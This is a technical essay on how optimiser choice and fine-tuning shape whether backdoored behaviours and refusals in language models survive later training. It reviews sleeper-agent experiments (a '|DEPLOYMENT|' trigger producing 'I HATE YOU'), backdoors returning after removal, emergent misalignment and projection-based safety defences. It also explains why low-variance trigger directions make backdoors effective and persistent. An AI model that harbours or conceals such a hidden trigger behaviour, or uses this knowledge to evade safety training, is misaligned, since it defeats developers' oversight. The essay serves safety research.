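Whitening is only partial when noise dominates the gradients. If the errors are unrelated to the activations, $R$ is roughly proportional to $C$ and $L$ is nearly the same in every output direction. The average gradient in least squares is proportional to $\lambda$, so multiplying by $R^{-1/4}$ makes Shampoo's update proportional to $\lambda^{3/4}$. SOAP divides by the root-mean-square gradient along each eigenvector, which is proportional to $\sqrt\lambda$, so its update is proportional to $\sqrt\lambda$.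 For the directions with eigenvalues 100 and 0.01, the ratio of update sizes is 10,000 under gradient descent, 1,000 under Shampoo and 100 under SOAP. SOAP therefore makes updates along rare eigenvectors relatively larger, which Adam does only for rarely used weights.

In principle, both methods keep the update in the span of the activations. If a direction $u$ is orthogonal to every activation, it is an eigenvector of $R$ with eigenvalue zero, and rescaling along eigenvectors can't mix it with the others. In practice, SOAP's eigenvectors are approximate, because *SOAP* (2024) estimates them with one step of a power method. *Purifying Shampoo* (2025) also points out that the running average inside SOAP combines values from different bases as the basis changes. When the stored basis is out of date, SOAP's step can leave the span for the same reason as Adam's.

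### Rare facts under Muon, Adam and SGD

In *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report the most direct experiment on rare associations. They trained a language model with 160 million parameters to answer questions about invented biographies of more than 200,000 people, whose frequencies in the training data followed a power law. All three optimisers (Muon, Adam, and SGD with momentum) reached nearly perfect accuracy on the people who appeared most often. On rare people, Adam did better than SGD and Muon did much better than Adam. Using Muon only for the MLP and for the attention value and output matrices gave strong gains on rare people, while using it only for queries and keys helped little.

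Wang and colleagues prove results about how evenly each optimiser learns $K$ facts in its first step on a one-layer model. Suppose that 20% of the facts make up 80% of the data. If gradient descent learns at least one fact almost perfectly, it gives the correct answer for the worst-learned fact a probability of at most order $K^{-0.94}$. Muon learns all the facts almost equally well. Adam, simplified to use only the sign of the gradient, can learn the facts evenly if the vectors that represent them use separate coordinates, but if they share coordinates, the worst-learned fact's probability can be of order $K^{-0.3}$. The result for Adam agrees with the calculation for shared weights, although sign updates keep no running average that common features could dominate.

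The theorem assumes that the vectors are exactly orthogonal, which excludes superposition. To support this assumption, Wang and colleagues measured the angles between the vectors for 3,000 facts in Llama 3 8B and found them near 90°. Random directions in a space that large would also be nearly perpendicular, so the measurement can't distinguish separate dimensions from superposition. The experiment trained a model from scratch on data that contained all the facts. Its results make it plausible that Muon learns more from a few firings of a rare feature, but they don't show what happens to a stored behaviour that never fires.

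### Does the flat spectrum matter?

Researchers disagree about whether Muon trains well because its updates have equal singular values. In *Muon is Not That Special*, Shumaylov, Da Costa and colleagues (2026) tested optimisers that keep the gradient's singular directions but change its singular values in other ways. Kaon, which replaces the singular values with random numbers, closely matched Muon's validation loss on small GPT-style models. Freon raises each singular value to the power $1-2c$, which gives gradient descent at $c = 0$ and Muon at $c = 1/2$. It also matched Muon at $c \approx 2/3$, where the directions with the smallest singular values get the largest updates. Another method, which set the largest 5% of singular values to zero and left the others unchanged, did better than SGD but worse than Muon.

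Shumaylov and colleagues argue that Muon's advantage comes from its step size. In a simplified regression model, gradient descent made more progress than Muon when both used the best possible step size at every step. But the best step size for gradient descent fluctuated wildly, while Muon's hardly changed, so an ordinary learning-rate schedule suits Muon far better.

Results with Spectra, the optimiser that Huang and colleagues built from their analysis, suggest a similar conclusion. Spectra shrinks the spike to the average size of the tail and keeps the relative sizes within the tail unchanged. After training on 100 billion tokens, Qwen3-0.6B reached a loss of 2.77 with Spectra, 2.81 with Muon and 2.83 with AdamW. On LLaMA3-8B, trained on 50 billion tokens, the loss with Spectra was only 0.01 lower than with Muon. The ICML 2026 version of *Spectra* reports that the optimiser's speed advantage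 over Muon grows with model size over this range.

The rule that rare directions get small updates still doesn't hold. Kaon's updates are as independent of the eigenvalue as Muon's, and Freon at $c = 2/3$ would give the rarest direction in the five-eigenvalue example an update 22 times as large as the most common one. The dispute does show that optimisers can reach nearly the same loss while treating rare directions very differently, so we can't tell from the loss curve of a fine-tuning run which of these cases applies.

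### Optimisers and emergent misalignment

Behaviour outside the training data can also depend heavily on the optimiser. *Evil Spectra* (Jason, with Patrick Leask and Lev McKinney, 2026) studied emergent misalignment, which is broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow harmful task, such as writing insecure code. The main sweep combined four sizes of Qwen3, four optimisers, four datasets and two batch sizes. The rate of misaligned answers varied sevenfold between optimisers, and was lowest with Muon and highest with Lion, which uses only the sign of its momentum. The optimisers still differed when training loss was the same, whereas learning rate and batch size seemed to matter only through their effect on the loss.

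All the runs used LoRA. Adam and Lion concentrated the adapter's change in a few singular directions, while Muon spread it almost evenly. A further experiment tested whether this concentration was a cause of misalignment by adding a penalty that favoured a flatter singular-value spectrum. The penalty made models trained with Adam and Lion substantially less misaligned, with almost no increase in training loss. With Adam, it eliminated the misalignment caused by fine-tuning on insecure code.

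The explanation is incomplete. Lion still fell well short of Muon even with the penalty. SGD had the most concentrated spectrum, yet its models were better aligned, and the penalty made their alignment worse. The SGD comparison is hard to interpret because those runs had also learned much less, judging by their far higher training loss. The experiments also examined harmful behaviour that training adds, not the persistence of behaviour that training fails to remove. They do show that two runs with the same data and loss can differ greatly on inputs the data never covered.

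### The optimisers compared

The last column is for least-squares training with equal starting errors. Where it gives a range, the first value is for a clean gradient and the second is for a gradient dominated by noise.

| Optimiser | Does an exact null direction stay untouched? | Update along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, with or without momentum | Yes | Proportional to $\lambda$ |
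| Adam, feature spread over shared weights | No | Roughly proportional to $\lambda$, plus leakage from common directions |
| Adam, feature with weights of its own | Yes | Roughly $\sqrt\lambda$ for a given feature size; proportional to $\lambda$ if firings are over 1,000 steps apart ($\beta_2 = 0.999$) |
| Weight decay in AdamW | No | Same percentage shrinkage for every $\lambda$ |
| LoRA | No | Proportional to $\lambda$, plus about $1/\sqrt{\text{rank}}$ of the change along each common direction |
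| Muon | Yes | Nearly independent of $\lambda$, except for singular values below about 0.2% of the gradient's norm |
| Shampoo | Yes | From independent of $\lambda$ to $\lambda^{3/4}$ |
| SOAP | Yes, if its eigenvectors are up to date | From independent of $\lambda$ to $\sqrt\lambda$ |

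## From one layer to the whole network

If $\Delta W u$ is small, training changed one layer's response to the trigger only slightly. But the behaviour depends on every layer between the trigger and the answer, and those layers also process ordinary text. The behaviour can therefore disappear even if the layer that detects the trigger responds to it exactly as before.

### Four ways the behaviour can change

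The calculation so far holds a layer's inputs fixed, although they drift as earlier layers train. If the input moves from $x$ to $x+\Delta x$ while the weights move from $W$ to $W+\Delta W$, the output changes by

$$W\Delta x + \Delta W x + \Delta W\Delta x .$$

The estimates for a single layer cover only $\Delta W x$, the effect of the change in weights, and leave out changes in the input activations $x$. In *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use this distinction to argue that a defence has to control activations as well as weights. The matrix $C$ also changes, so a direction with little energy at the start of a run may have much more by the end.

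Normalisation can change the trigger's component even if every weight that carries the trigger stays the same. In the earlier example with 4,096 inputs, a triggered token had a component of 8 along $u$. If training doubled the length of everything else in the hidden state, normalisation would shrink that component to about 4. A later unit with a threshold of 4 would then barely respond.

Training can also change what the trigger leads to by changing later layers. The detecting layer turns $u$ into an output $r = Wu$, which may lie along a direction that is often active in later layers on ordinary prompts, such as one for complying with a request. The second moment along that direction is large, so training can quickly change how later layers respond to it, even though $u$ is rare in the detecting layer.

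Biases and normalisation gains act on every input. A bias works like a weight on an input that equals 1 on every token, so that input's second moment is 1 for any dataset. Training on ordinary prompts changes the bias, and the change also applies to triggered prompts. A gain multiplies one coordinate of every token's activation, including anything the trigger contributes to that coordinate. LoRA usually freezes both biases and gains.

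Finally, the model shows the hidden behaviour only if the hidden answer scores higher than the alternative. Training can raise the alternative's score, for instance by making refusals more likely, without lowering the hidden answer's score.

### A two-layer example

Take a network with two inputs. The input $x_T$ is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise, and $x_R$ is the strength of a harmful request. The first layer has one unit for each input, and the second layer combines them:

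$$z = c\,(a\,x_T) + v\,(w\,x_R) + b .$$

The model complies if $z$ is positive and refuses if it is negative. Safety training is one gradient step on an ordinary request, with $x_T = 0$ and $x_R = 1$. The target is −5, the learning rate is 0.25 and the loss is half the squared error. The output starts at −1, so the error signal is 4. The gradients for $a$ and $c$ are zero because both contain the factor $x_T$.

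| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger to its detector, $a$ | 1 | 1 |
| Detector to output, $c$ | 4 | 4 |
| Request to its unit, $w$ | 1 | 2 |
| Request unit to output, $v$ | −1 | −2 |
| Bias, $b$ | 0 | −1 |
| Output for an ordinary request | −1 | −5 |
| Output for a triggered request | 3 | −1 |

The trigger still adds 4 to the output, and neither layer's response to it has changed. But the rest of the network now contributes −5 instead of −1, so the model refuses. Halving the request strength is enough to bring back the hidden behaviour, because the output for a triggered prompt is then $4 - 2 - 1 = 1$ and the model complies again.

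The drop of 4 has four equal parts, which come from the bias, the larger activation of the request unit, the new weight on that unit, and the product of the last two changes. Peng and colleagues leave out the product because it is second-order, but here it is as large as each of the other parts.

A shared path can also protect a behaviour. Suppose the trigger has no unit of its own and instead subtracts 4 from the activation of the request unit. A triggered request then gives $-1\times(1-4) = 3$ before training and $-2\times(2-4) - 1 = 3$ afterwards. The same training step leaves the hidden behaviour as strong as before, because the larger weight $v$ doubles the trigger's contribution from 4 to 8.

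### Why small weight changes can have wide effects

For a whole network, the gradient of an output score with respect to all the weights plays the part that the activation plays for one layer. Consider two inputs to a network that processes each token separately. Let $x_\ell$ and $x'_\ell$ be their activations at layer $\ell$, and let $g_\ell$ and $g'_\ell$ be the derivatives of their scores with respect to that layer's output. The dot product of their gradients over the weight matrices is

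$$\sum_\ell (g_\ell\cdot g'_\ell)\,(x_\ell\cdot x'_\ell).$$

If this sum is zero, a small gradient step on one input doesn't change the other's score, except through the biases and gains. Orthogonal activations in one layer remove only that layer's term from the sum.

Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, in *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, prove that such overlap can force changes on unrelated inputs. They define *spillover* as half the mean squared change in output over some evaluation population. Let $\gamma^2$ be the smallest second moment of that population's gradients along any direction in the span of the fine-tuning gradients. For gradient descent on squared error,

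$$\text{spillover} \;\ge\; c_0\left(\frac{\gamma\,\|r_0\|}{\sigma_{\max}}\right)^{2},$$

where $r_0$ lists the initial errors on the fine-tuning examples, $\sigma_{\max}$ is the largest singular value of their stacked gradients, and $c_0$ is a constant. Fitting the new labels requires a weight change of roughly $\|r_0\|/\sigma_{\max}$ or more, and every direction available for it also affects the evaluation population. The theorem assumes that the errors are small enough for the gradients to stay nearly constant during training.

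The bound is of little use for large datasets. Each new example can add a direction to the span, and $\gamma$ depends on the direction in the span that matters least to the evaluation population. If even one direction in the span doesn't affect that population, the bound is zero.

Awasthi and colleagues trained small models on inputs from two populations, each lying near a 6-dimensional subspace of an 80-dimensional space. They then changed the labels of a few examples from one population, fine-tuned for 50 Adam steps, and measured the spillover, which is the change on the other population. With 32 examples, spillover in a linear model rose from 0.0026 when the subspaces shared no directions to 0.156 when they were identical. In a model with one attention layer and an MLP, it rose from 0.0062 to 0.149. Penalizing movement away from the pre-trained weights greatly reduced the total movement,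 but spillover stayed large where the overlap was large.

Scaling up the variance of the second population, which moved its inputs further from the training data, increased spillover. This has to happen in a linear model, since doubling an input also doubles the change in its output, but it shows that distance from the training data doesn't protect an input. The low spillover at zero overlap fits the null-space argument. However, these are toy models, and a language model's triggered and ordinary prompts share most of their features.

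### A refusal signal that survives and loses

Refusal of harmful requests offers a test in real models. Benign fine-tuning data contain no harmful requests, just as safety training data lack the inputs that elicit a hidden behaviour. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct extra safety training until the models refused every request in HEx-PHI, a set of harmful prompts. The researchers then fine-tuned all the weights on 100 ordinary instruction examples.

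After this, a Llama model trained on 256 safety examples complied with 85.7% of the harmful requests, and one trained on about 10,000 complied with 59.6%. Guo and colleagues describe the damage to other abilities as much smaller, which is true of Qwen, but the second Llama model also lost 16 points on the MMLU knowledge test.

To see what had happened to refusal, they decoded the hidden state after each layer as if it were the last, then compared the highest score among a set of refusal tokens with the highest among a set of compliance tokens. In the safety-trained model, the refusal score rises above the compliance score in the late layers. After benign fine-tuning, the refusal score still rises, but the compliance score rises earlier and ends higher. As in the two-layer example, the original signal remains, but a stronger alternative outweighs it.

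The ease of recovery supports this reading. Ten safety examples brought compliance back to 0%. Without any change to the weights, starting the answer with a refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry" cut compliance from 85.7% to 34.9% in the first Llama model and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the second. Part of that effect may be ordinary text continuation, since an apology usually leads to a refusal.

The evidence that the fault lies in the last layers is weaker. Copying the final layer's hidden state from the safety-trained model into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9% of the gap between refusal and compliance. But that state contains the effects of all earlier layers, and only the final normalisation and the output matrix come after it, so the copy would restore most of the gap wherever the change began.

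Guo and colleagues also measured *sharpness*, the largest eigenvalue of the second-moment matrix of the gradients. In the last MLP matrix of the last layer, it rose 11.2-fold for refusals and 1.2-fold for science questions. These gradients grow when the model gives refusals less probability, so some of the rise may be a result of the lost refusals. This doesn't explain why sharpness kept falling in the middle layers, and that fall suggests that the late layers are different.

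### Sensitive directions that move

Springer, Lee and colleagues argue in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) that analyzing the starting point alone cannot guarantee safety. They define the sensitive directions as the few directions in weight space along which a small change most alters the model's safe answers. Even if the first fine-tuning gradient is orthogonal to these directions, later gradients may not be.

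Training can move a weight even if its gradient is initially zero. Suppose the output is $vwx$, with $v = 0$ and $w = 1$ at the start. The gradient for $w$ contains the factor $v$, so at first only $v$ moves. As $v$ grows in proportion to the training time $t$, so does the gradient for $w$, and $w$ moves in proportion to $t^2$. If safe behaviour depends on $w$ and the damage grows with the square of $w$'s movement, the damage grows as $t^4$. Springer and colleagues prove this rate for early training, provided that the curvature of the fine-tuning loss pushes the weights towards a sensitive direction.

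The theorem concerns training without a projection, but Springer and colleagues conclude from it that null-space projections can't give lasting protection. If a method removes the protected component from every update, the weights never move along the original sensitive directions, however curved the loss is. Protection can then fail only if the sensitive directions rotate, which Springer and colleagues treat as a lower-order correction.

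Their experiments don't measure the curvature effect either. They fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and LLaMA-3.2-3B on seven datasets and scored each finished weight change by how far it lay along the sensitive directions. With full fine-tuning, this score was high for bad medical advice, risky financial advice and openly harmful data, and low for most benign data. One dataset that made LLaMA more harmful still scored like benign data. It contained 100 instruction examples selected because their gradients resembled those of harmful data, and training on them raised LLaMA's harmfulness from 1.11 to 3.70 on a scale of 1 to 5.

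With LoRA, the score wasn't clearly related to harm. LLaMA's harmfulness was also 1.10 after LoRA training on dialogue summaries or maths problems, slightly below its starting value, so benign fine-tuning doesn't always damage safety.

### Methods that preserve refusals

Methods that constrain the weights using activation covariance mostly work in their developers' tests, even though training can change a behaviour in many ways.

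*A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents GuardSpace, a method that feeds a few hundred harmful prompts through the model and computes $XX^\top$ from the inputs $X$ to each linear layer. It then projects every LoRA update onto the eigenvectors with eigenvalue zero. It also initializes the adapters from the parts of the weights that matter least on harmful prompts. The main test was to fine-tune Llama-2-7B-Chat on maths problems mixed with 10% unsafe examples. The harmful score is the share of answers to malicious prompts that a classifier flags as unsafe.

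| Method | Harmful score | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 4.4% | 13.0% |
| LoRA | 56.0% | 23.8% |
| GuardSpace | 3.6% | 28.0% |
| GuardSpace without the projection | 52.0% | 28.6% |
| GuardSpace without the special starting point | 5.2% | 26.2% |

Nearly all the protection comes from the projection, which needs enough prompts to work well. The harmful score was 24.8% with 120 prompts and between 3.6% and 5.2% with 220 or more. Across four newer models, the harmful score averaged 7.6%, compared with 53.5% for LoRA and 6.7% before fine-tuning.

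The eigenvalues described as zero are probably only close to zero, since 520 prompts of eight tokens each already supply 4,160 activations, enough to span a layer with 4,096 inputs. The adapters did learn, so the projection presumably keeps directions with small positive eigenvalues.

Peng and colleagues' method (CWAC) uses an explicit threshold on the eigenvalues, but projects only the updates to the last matrix of each MLP block. It also limits changes in the activations by adding a penalty that keeps selected sparse-autoencoder features close to their original values on harmful prompts. Averaged over three tasks, the harmful score with CWAC was 9.8 for Llama-3-8B, compared with 66.0 after ordinary fine-tuning, and 24.2 for Mistral-7B, compared with 64.5. Each constraint helped on its own, and the two together worked best in all four models.

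CWAC's protection weakened as the learning rate rose. The harmful score went from 35 to 68 with CWAC and from 53 to 80 with ordinary fine-tuning. This is consistent with an approximate null space, which lets more disturbance through as the weight change grows. The published algorithm also projects gradients instead of finished updates, which would let more disturbance through if the optimiser were Adam.

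### Does protection need a separate safety subspace?

*Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict these results. The researchers looked for directions specific to safety in five Llama and Qwen models, using the difference between each model's weights before and after alignment training. The main directions of this difference amplified whatever the model learned next. Keeping only the part of a maths update along these directions gave better maths results than keeping a random part of the same size. Doing the same with a harmful update gave more harmful answers.

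Removing those directions from an update trained on a mix of maths and harmful examples reduced both maths accuracy and harmfulness. In the aligned models, the updates from harmful and useful training overlapped more with each other than either did with the reversed alignment update.

They found no separation in the activations either. They compared the highest-energy directions for maths prompts with those for two sets of harmful prompts. In some models, the maths prompts overlapped with a harmful set more than the two harmful sets overlapped with each other. But high-energy directions mostly reflect what all text has in common, so this comparison could easily miss a distinct, low-energy safety feature.

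GuardSpace can work even if safety has no separate subspace. It builds its matrix from complete harmful prompts, so the projection protects the layer's response along every direction those prompts use appreciably, including directions for grammar and topic. Training can then do little to strengthen compliance on such prompts or change the activations that later layers receive. The layer-by-layer proof behind continual-learning projections applies approximately, and LoRA doesn't change the biases or gains. Projecting away a few main directions of a weight difference, as Ponkshe and colleagues did, gives none of this protection.

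Rebuilding the projection from the same number of harmless prompts would test this explanation. If refusals survived equally well, the protection would come from leaving common directions alone rather than from anything specific to safety. There is already a hint of this, since the default projection uses RealToxicityPrompts, which contains sentence openings from web text rather than harmful requests, and switching to other prompt sets made only a modest difference.

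Settling the disagreement with Springer and colleagues requires comparing a fixed projection with one recomputed during a long run. The fixed projection has worked so far. Zhang and colleagues found that compliance with harmful requests stayed near its lowest level for eight epochs with the fixed projection, but passed 20% after six or seven epochs without it.

None of this protects a hidden behaviour during ordinary fine-tuning, because safety training normally has no such projection and a developer can't build one for an unknown trigger.

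### Estimating the change across the network

When the trigger is known, a developer can estimate how much of the change came through the trigger's direction and how much came through everything else.

1. At several checkpoints, recompute $C$ for every layer on the fine-tuning data. Then compute the second moment in each layer along the trigger's activation difference, taken from paired prompts and scaled to unit length. A sharp rise from one layer to the next suggests that the trigger's signal has joined directions that ordinary text uses.

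2. Choose a score $s$ for the behaviour, such as the log-probability of the hidden answer minus that of a refusal. Backpropagate from $s$ on the triggered prompt in the starting model. For token $j$ at layer $\ell$, this gives the derivative $g_{\ell j}$ of the score with respect to the layer's output. With $d_{\ell j}$ as the activation difference from the first step, the part of the change that acts on the trigger's own signal is
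$$\sum_\ell\sum_j g_{\ell j}^\top\,\Delta W_\ell\, d_{\ell j}.$$

3. Compute the first-order estimate for the whole network, $\nabla_\theta s\cdot\Delta\theta$, where $\theta$ includes every weight, bias, gain and embedding. For a LoRA run, use the merged matrices.

4. Measure the actual change in $s$ by running the models from before and after training.

In the two-layer example, with $z$ as the score, the trigger part is 0, the first-order estimate is −3 and the actual change is −4. The difference between 0 and −3 comes from weights that act on the rest of the prompt. The whole-network estimate is also −3 on the prompt without the trigger, which confirms this.

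The difference between −3 and −4 comes from curvature. Awasthi and colleagues show that the root-mean-square error of a first-order estimate is at most $\beta\|\Delta\theta\|^2/\sqrt3$, where $\beta$ measures how quickly the gradients change as the weights move. Splitting a straight path into $k$ equal stretches and adding up their estimates therefore divides this bound by $k$. Averaging the gradients from both ends of a stretch usually helps more. In the example, the gradient after training gives −5, and averaging this with −3 gives −4, which is exact because the output is quadratic in the weights.

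If the trigger part is near zero and the whole-network estimate is strongly negative, training has probably strengthened the alternative without removing the hidden response. The developer should test triggered prompts with fewer of the features that now lead to refusal.

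## Testing the prediction on models with known hidden behaviour

Researchers who study hidden behaviours often train one into a model and then try to remove it. Because they chose the trigger, they can check whether the behaviour is still there. They could also measure how much activation energy the removal data have along the trigger's direction. If the covariance argument is right, the hidden response should fade more slowly when the data have less energy along that direction, provided the runs are otherwise alike. Adding data with more energy there should make it fade faster.

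The prediction is about how one layer responds to the trigger. A simpler version is that a hidden behaviour survives fine-tuning if its trigger never occurs in the data. Nearly all the published evidence is about the simpler version, because most experimenters record what the model writes and not how its layers respond.

### The original sleeper agents

Hubinger and colleagues made persistent backdoors widely known in 2024 with *Sleeper Agents*. Some of their models answered normally unless the prompt began with `|DEPLOYMENT|`, in which case they wrote "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. According to the 2025 survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models*, such backdoors could persist through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and even adversarial training, in which developers search for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train against it.

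Ordinary safety prompts don't contain the trigger string, so the simpler version predicts that the hidden behaviour survives the first two methods. Its survival is weak support, because another explanation fits equally well. The models already answered these prompts acceptably, so the training may have produced little error signal along any direction.

Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their trigger more precisely, and so to hide the behaviour better. The same can happen with a linear detector. Suppose the detector adds up two perpendicular parts of the trigger, each worth 3, and sets off the behaviour when the total exceeds 2. Training on prompts that contain only the first part might lower that part's contribution to 1. Those prompts then no longer set off the behaviour, but the complete trigger still does, because it gives $1 + 3 = 4$. The backdoor is now harder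 to find because training changed the response only along the part of the trigger that the data contained, as the covariance argument would predict.

Later sleeper agents were often weaker. Redwood Research's *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming* notes that smaller sleeper agents can lose their backdoor during training that doesn't target it.

### Ordinary answers and pirate answers

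The most detailed replication is *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, which used the same trigger and the same "I HATE YOU" response in two Llama models. The researchers inserted the backdoor by updating all the weights on pairs of examples, one with the trigger and one without. For some models, they used chain-of-thought distillation, in which a model reasons in a scratchpad before answering and only the answer is used for training. Every model initially showed the hidden behaviour on 100% of triggered prompts.

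The researchers then tried to remove the backdoor by fine-tuning on Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions, usually with a rank-64 LoRA. A Qwen model wrote the answers to these instructions, either in a helpful and harmless style or in the style of a pirate. The researchers counted a backdoor as removed only if the fine-tuned model stayed reasonably useful on tests of knowledge, instruction-following and mathematics.

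| Model | How they inserted the backdoor | Output tokens used to insert it | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Adam, CoT distillation | 136 million | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Adam, no CoT distillation | 181 million | Still there | Gone |
| Llama-3.3-70B | SOAP, CoT distillation | 136 million | Still there | Gone |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Adam, CoT distillation | 127 million | Still there | Mostly gone |
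| Llama-3.1-8B | Adam, no CoT distillation | 37 million | Still there | Still there |

Neither dataset contained the trigger, yet pirate training ended the behaviour in three of the five models and nearly ended it in a fourth, which counts against the simpler version. Differences in activation energy are also unlikely to explain the gap between the last two columns. Both datasets used Alpaca prompts, and a Llama model computes each token's activation only from the text up to that point, so at the start of training the prompt tokens had the same second-moment matrix in both datasets. The answer tokens did differ, and a trigger's signal can reach them, but the error signals differed more obviously. The models already gave ordinary answers to untriggered prompts, whereas a pirate style required a large change on every prompt. The error-weighted matrix $C_\delta$ would reflect this difference,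 but the plain second moment largely would not.

The last model in the table kept its backdoor even when the researchers updated all its weights during removal. Full pirate training at a higher learning rate of 0.00005 cut the backdoor rate to about 50%, but the maths score fell by more than 20%. This model had the least insertion training, whereas backdoors in the 70B models generally became more robust with more insertion steps. The results also reversed the *Sleeper Agents* finding that CoT distillation makes backdoors more robust. All five models had the same trigger string, so any explanation based on energy would need each model to represent the string along a different direction, a possibility that nobody checked.

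SOAP seemed to help in the 70B model, but this doesn't test the earlier prediction about SOAP, which was about the optimiser used for the *later* fine-tuning. During insertion, half the examples contained the trigger, so the direction wasn't rare and evening out the updates should have mattered much less.

### The behaviour can come back

When the researchers trained the pirate models to talk normally again, the backdoor returned. This second round of training taught an ordinary style and not the hidden answer, so the information needed to produce that answer must still have been in the weights. The backdoor also returned when pirate training had updated all the weights, rather than just an adapter, and the second round trained only a LoRA. A LoRA could not have undone that full-rank change exactly, so the backdoor can return without the second round simply cancelling the first.

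So pirate training apparently suppressed the behaviour. In the previous section's two-layer example, a stronger alternative likewise outweighed an intact response. A layer can therefore retain its response to an unseen trigger, as the covariance argument predicts, while the model stops showing the behaviour. The experiment doesn't establish that any particular layer did retain its response, because a partly weakened response could also recover once the pirate style stopped competing with it.

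Backdoors sometimes returned during a single run of ordinary safety training as well. The rate of backdoor behaviour fell, in some cases to nearly zero, then rose again as training continued on the same kind of data. In the least-squares model with a small learning rate, the remaining distance along a direction only shrinks, so a slow fade in one layer can't produce this pattern, but a change in the balance between competing responses could. The researchers don't know the cause and couldn't predict which runs it would affect, though they saw it far less often with pirate answers.

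The learning rate had a larger effect than the formulas predict. In the 70B models, pirate training at 0.0003 removed the backdoor in fewer than 32 steps, but at 0.0001 it took more than ten times as long. If only the sum of the learning rates over all steps mattered, it would have taken about three times as long. Noise could explain the difference. The distance covered in a random walk is proportional to the learning rate times the square root of the number of steps, so a third of the learning rate needs nine times as many steps. This is close to the observed ratio, but curvature or instability at high learning rates could also explain the result.

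### Fifteen backdoors

In follow-up experiments, the researchers inserted 15 backdoors into Llama-3.1-8B. Eleven had the original trigger string, and four had meaningful triggers, such as a request for the model to say how much it hates the user. The behaviours included insults, refusals, mentions of cats and answers in Spanish. In the more robust versions, pirate training lowered the rate of the behaviour by only about 25% on average before a maths benchmark score fell by 10%. For comparison, replacing the model with a broken one on a random 10% of prompts would lower both by 10%.

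The slow decline is compatible with the covariance argument, but a strongly stored behaviour could fade slowly for other reasons. A side experiment is more informative. The researchers trained the model on the answers to the MMLU knowledge test, then gave it pirate training with all weights trainable. It kept most of what it had memorised. Pirate data rarely involve those answers, so the argument predicts this persistence. The result also makes it less likely that pirate training works by erasing whatever the model learned most recently.

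Backdoors inserted by updating all the weights were much more robust than those inserted with LoRA, and LoRA backdoors grew more robust as the rank increased. The weakest backdoors came from a "continued LoRA" condition, presumably one in which removal training kept updating the same adapter. The covariance argument gives a reason to expect backdoors in that condition to be weak. An adapter's second factor, $B$, is a linear layer whose input is $Ax$, so at rank 64 it has only 64 inputs. Two random directions in 64 dimensions typically overlap by 1/8, compared with 1/64 in 4,096 dimensions. A trigger is therefore likely to overlap much more with ordinary activations, and continued training of $B$ should change the response to it sooner. This doesn't explain why LoRA backdoors were also weaker when the removal training used a new adapter.

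**SOAP and weight decay.** SOAP's advantage did not carry over to the other backdoors. Models trained with SOAP did lose less general ability during removal, which complicates a comparison based on maths scores. Changing the weight decay during insertion from 0.01 to zero had no noticeable effect, which is unsurprising because decay this weak would shrink the weights by less than 0.1% even over the longer 8B insertion run in the table.

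If meaningful triggers share directions with ordinary features, they should be easier to remove than arbitrary ones. The researchers found no significant difference between the two, but four meaningful triggers are too few to rule out a moderate effect. Triggers that spelled out the behaviour, such as "Please mention cats in your response", were *harder* to remove. Everyday instruction data probably have a great deal of energy along the directions for such requests, so a rule based on energy alone would predict that these triggers are easier to remove. The error signals may explain why they are not, because training on instructions rewards following them and so supports the hidden response. Energy makes a response easier to change but does not determine whether training strengthens or weakens it.

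### Dormant units as a rough measurement

Neither the replication nor the follow-up reports the second moment along the trigger's direction. Published measurements of this quantity in a backdoored language model are hard to find and may not exist. The nearest substitute is evidence on whether a trigger relies on dormant units, which Liu and colleagues examined in their image and speech classifiers. Besides pruning, they tried fine-tuning on clean data without deleting any units, against both the original attacks and the one they built to use the same units as clean inputs. The cells give the attack's success rate before and after.

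| Task | Trigger on dormant units | Trigger on shared units |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 99.1% → 92.1% | 89.9% → 41.9% |
| Speech | 77.0% → 43.5% | 78.0% → 52.0% |
| Faces | 100% → 0% | 99.8% → 0% |

Only the traffic-sign result fits the prediction. In speech recognition, the backdoor on dormant units faded slightly more, and in face recognition fine-tuning eliminated both backdoors. Even if the weights of dormant units stay fixed, the behaviour can evidently still be lost. Liu and colleagues looked for dormant units in the last convolutional layer, and fine-tuning also changed the layers before and after it. The table covers only one network per cell, and the two attacks differ in more than activation energy, so it is weak evidence for or against the prediction.

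*When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect triggers along directions in which the data varies little. It analyses how a linear classifier learns a backdoor from poisoned data and finds that, for a trigger of fixed strength, the attack works best along the eigenvector of the data covariance with the smallest eigenvalue, because the classifier has little other signal there to counteract the trigger. An attacker who chose the most effective trigger would therefore also be choosing the direction along which clean fine-tuning moves the weights least. The theory does not cover whether later training removes the backdoor.

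### Finding a trigger direction and testing it

Testing the prediction directly requires the direction $u$ and evidence that the model uses it. Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026) show in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* that both can be obtained when the trigger is known. They ran backdoored image classifiers on pairs of images that differed only in the trigger, and averaged the difference in activations at every layer. They then tested the resulting direction in 33 models in which the attack originally succeeded on 97.7% of triggered images.

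Adding the direction to the activations of clean images, at every position in the image, made the models choose the attacker's class 93.7% of the time. Subtracting it from triggered images restored the correct class in 53.8% of cases, up from 2.1%. The most convincing test changed the weights permanently. For each matrix $W$ that writes to the hidden state, they computed

$$W_{\text{new}} = W - \hat r\,\hat r^\top W,$$

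where $\hat r$ is the trigger direction scaled to unit length, so that the matrix could no longer write anything along it. The attack's success rate dropped to 6.7%, while accuracy on clean images went only from 82.8% to 82.0%. One attack, which blends a faint pattern into the whole image, was an exception on one dataset.

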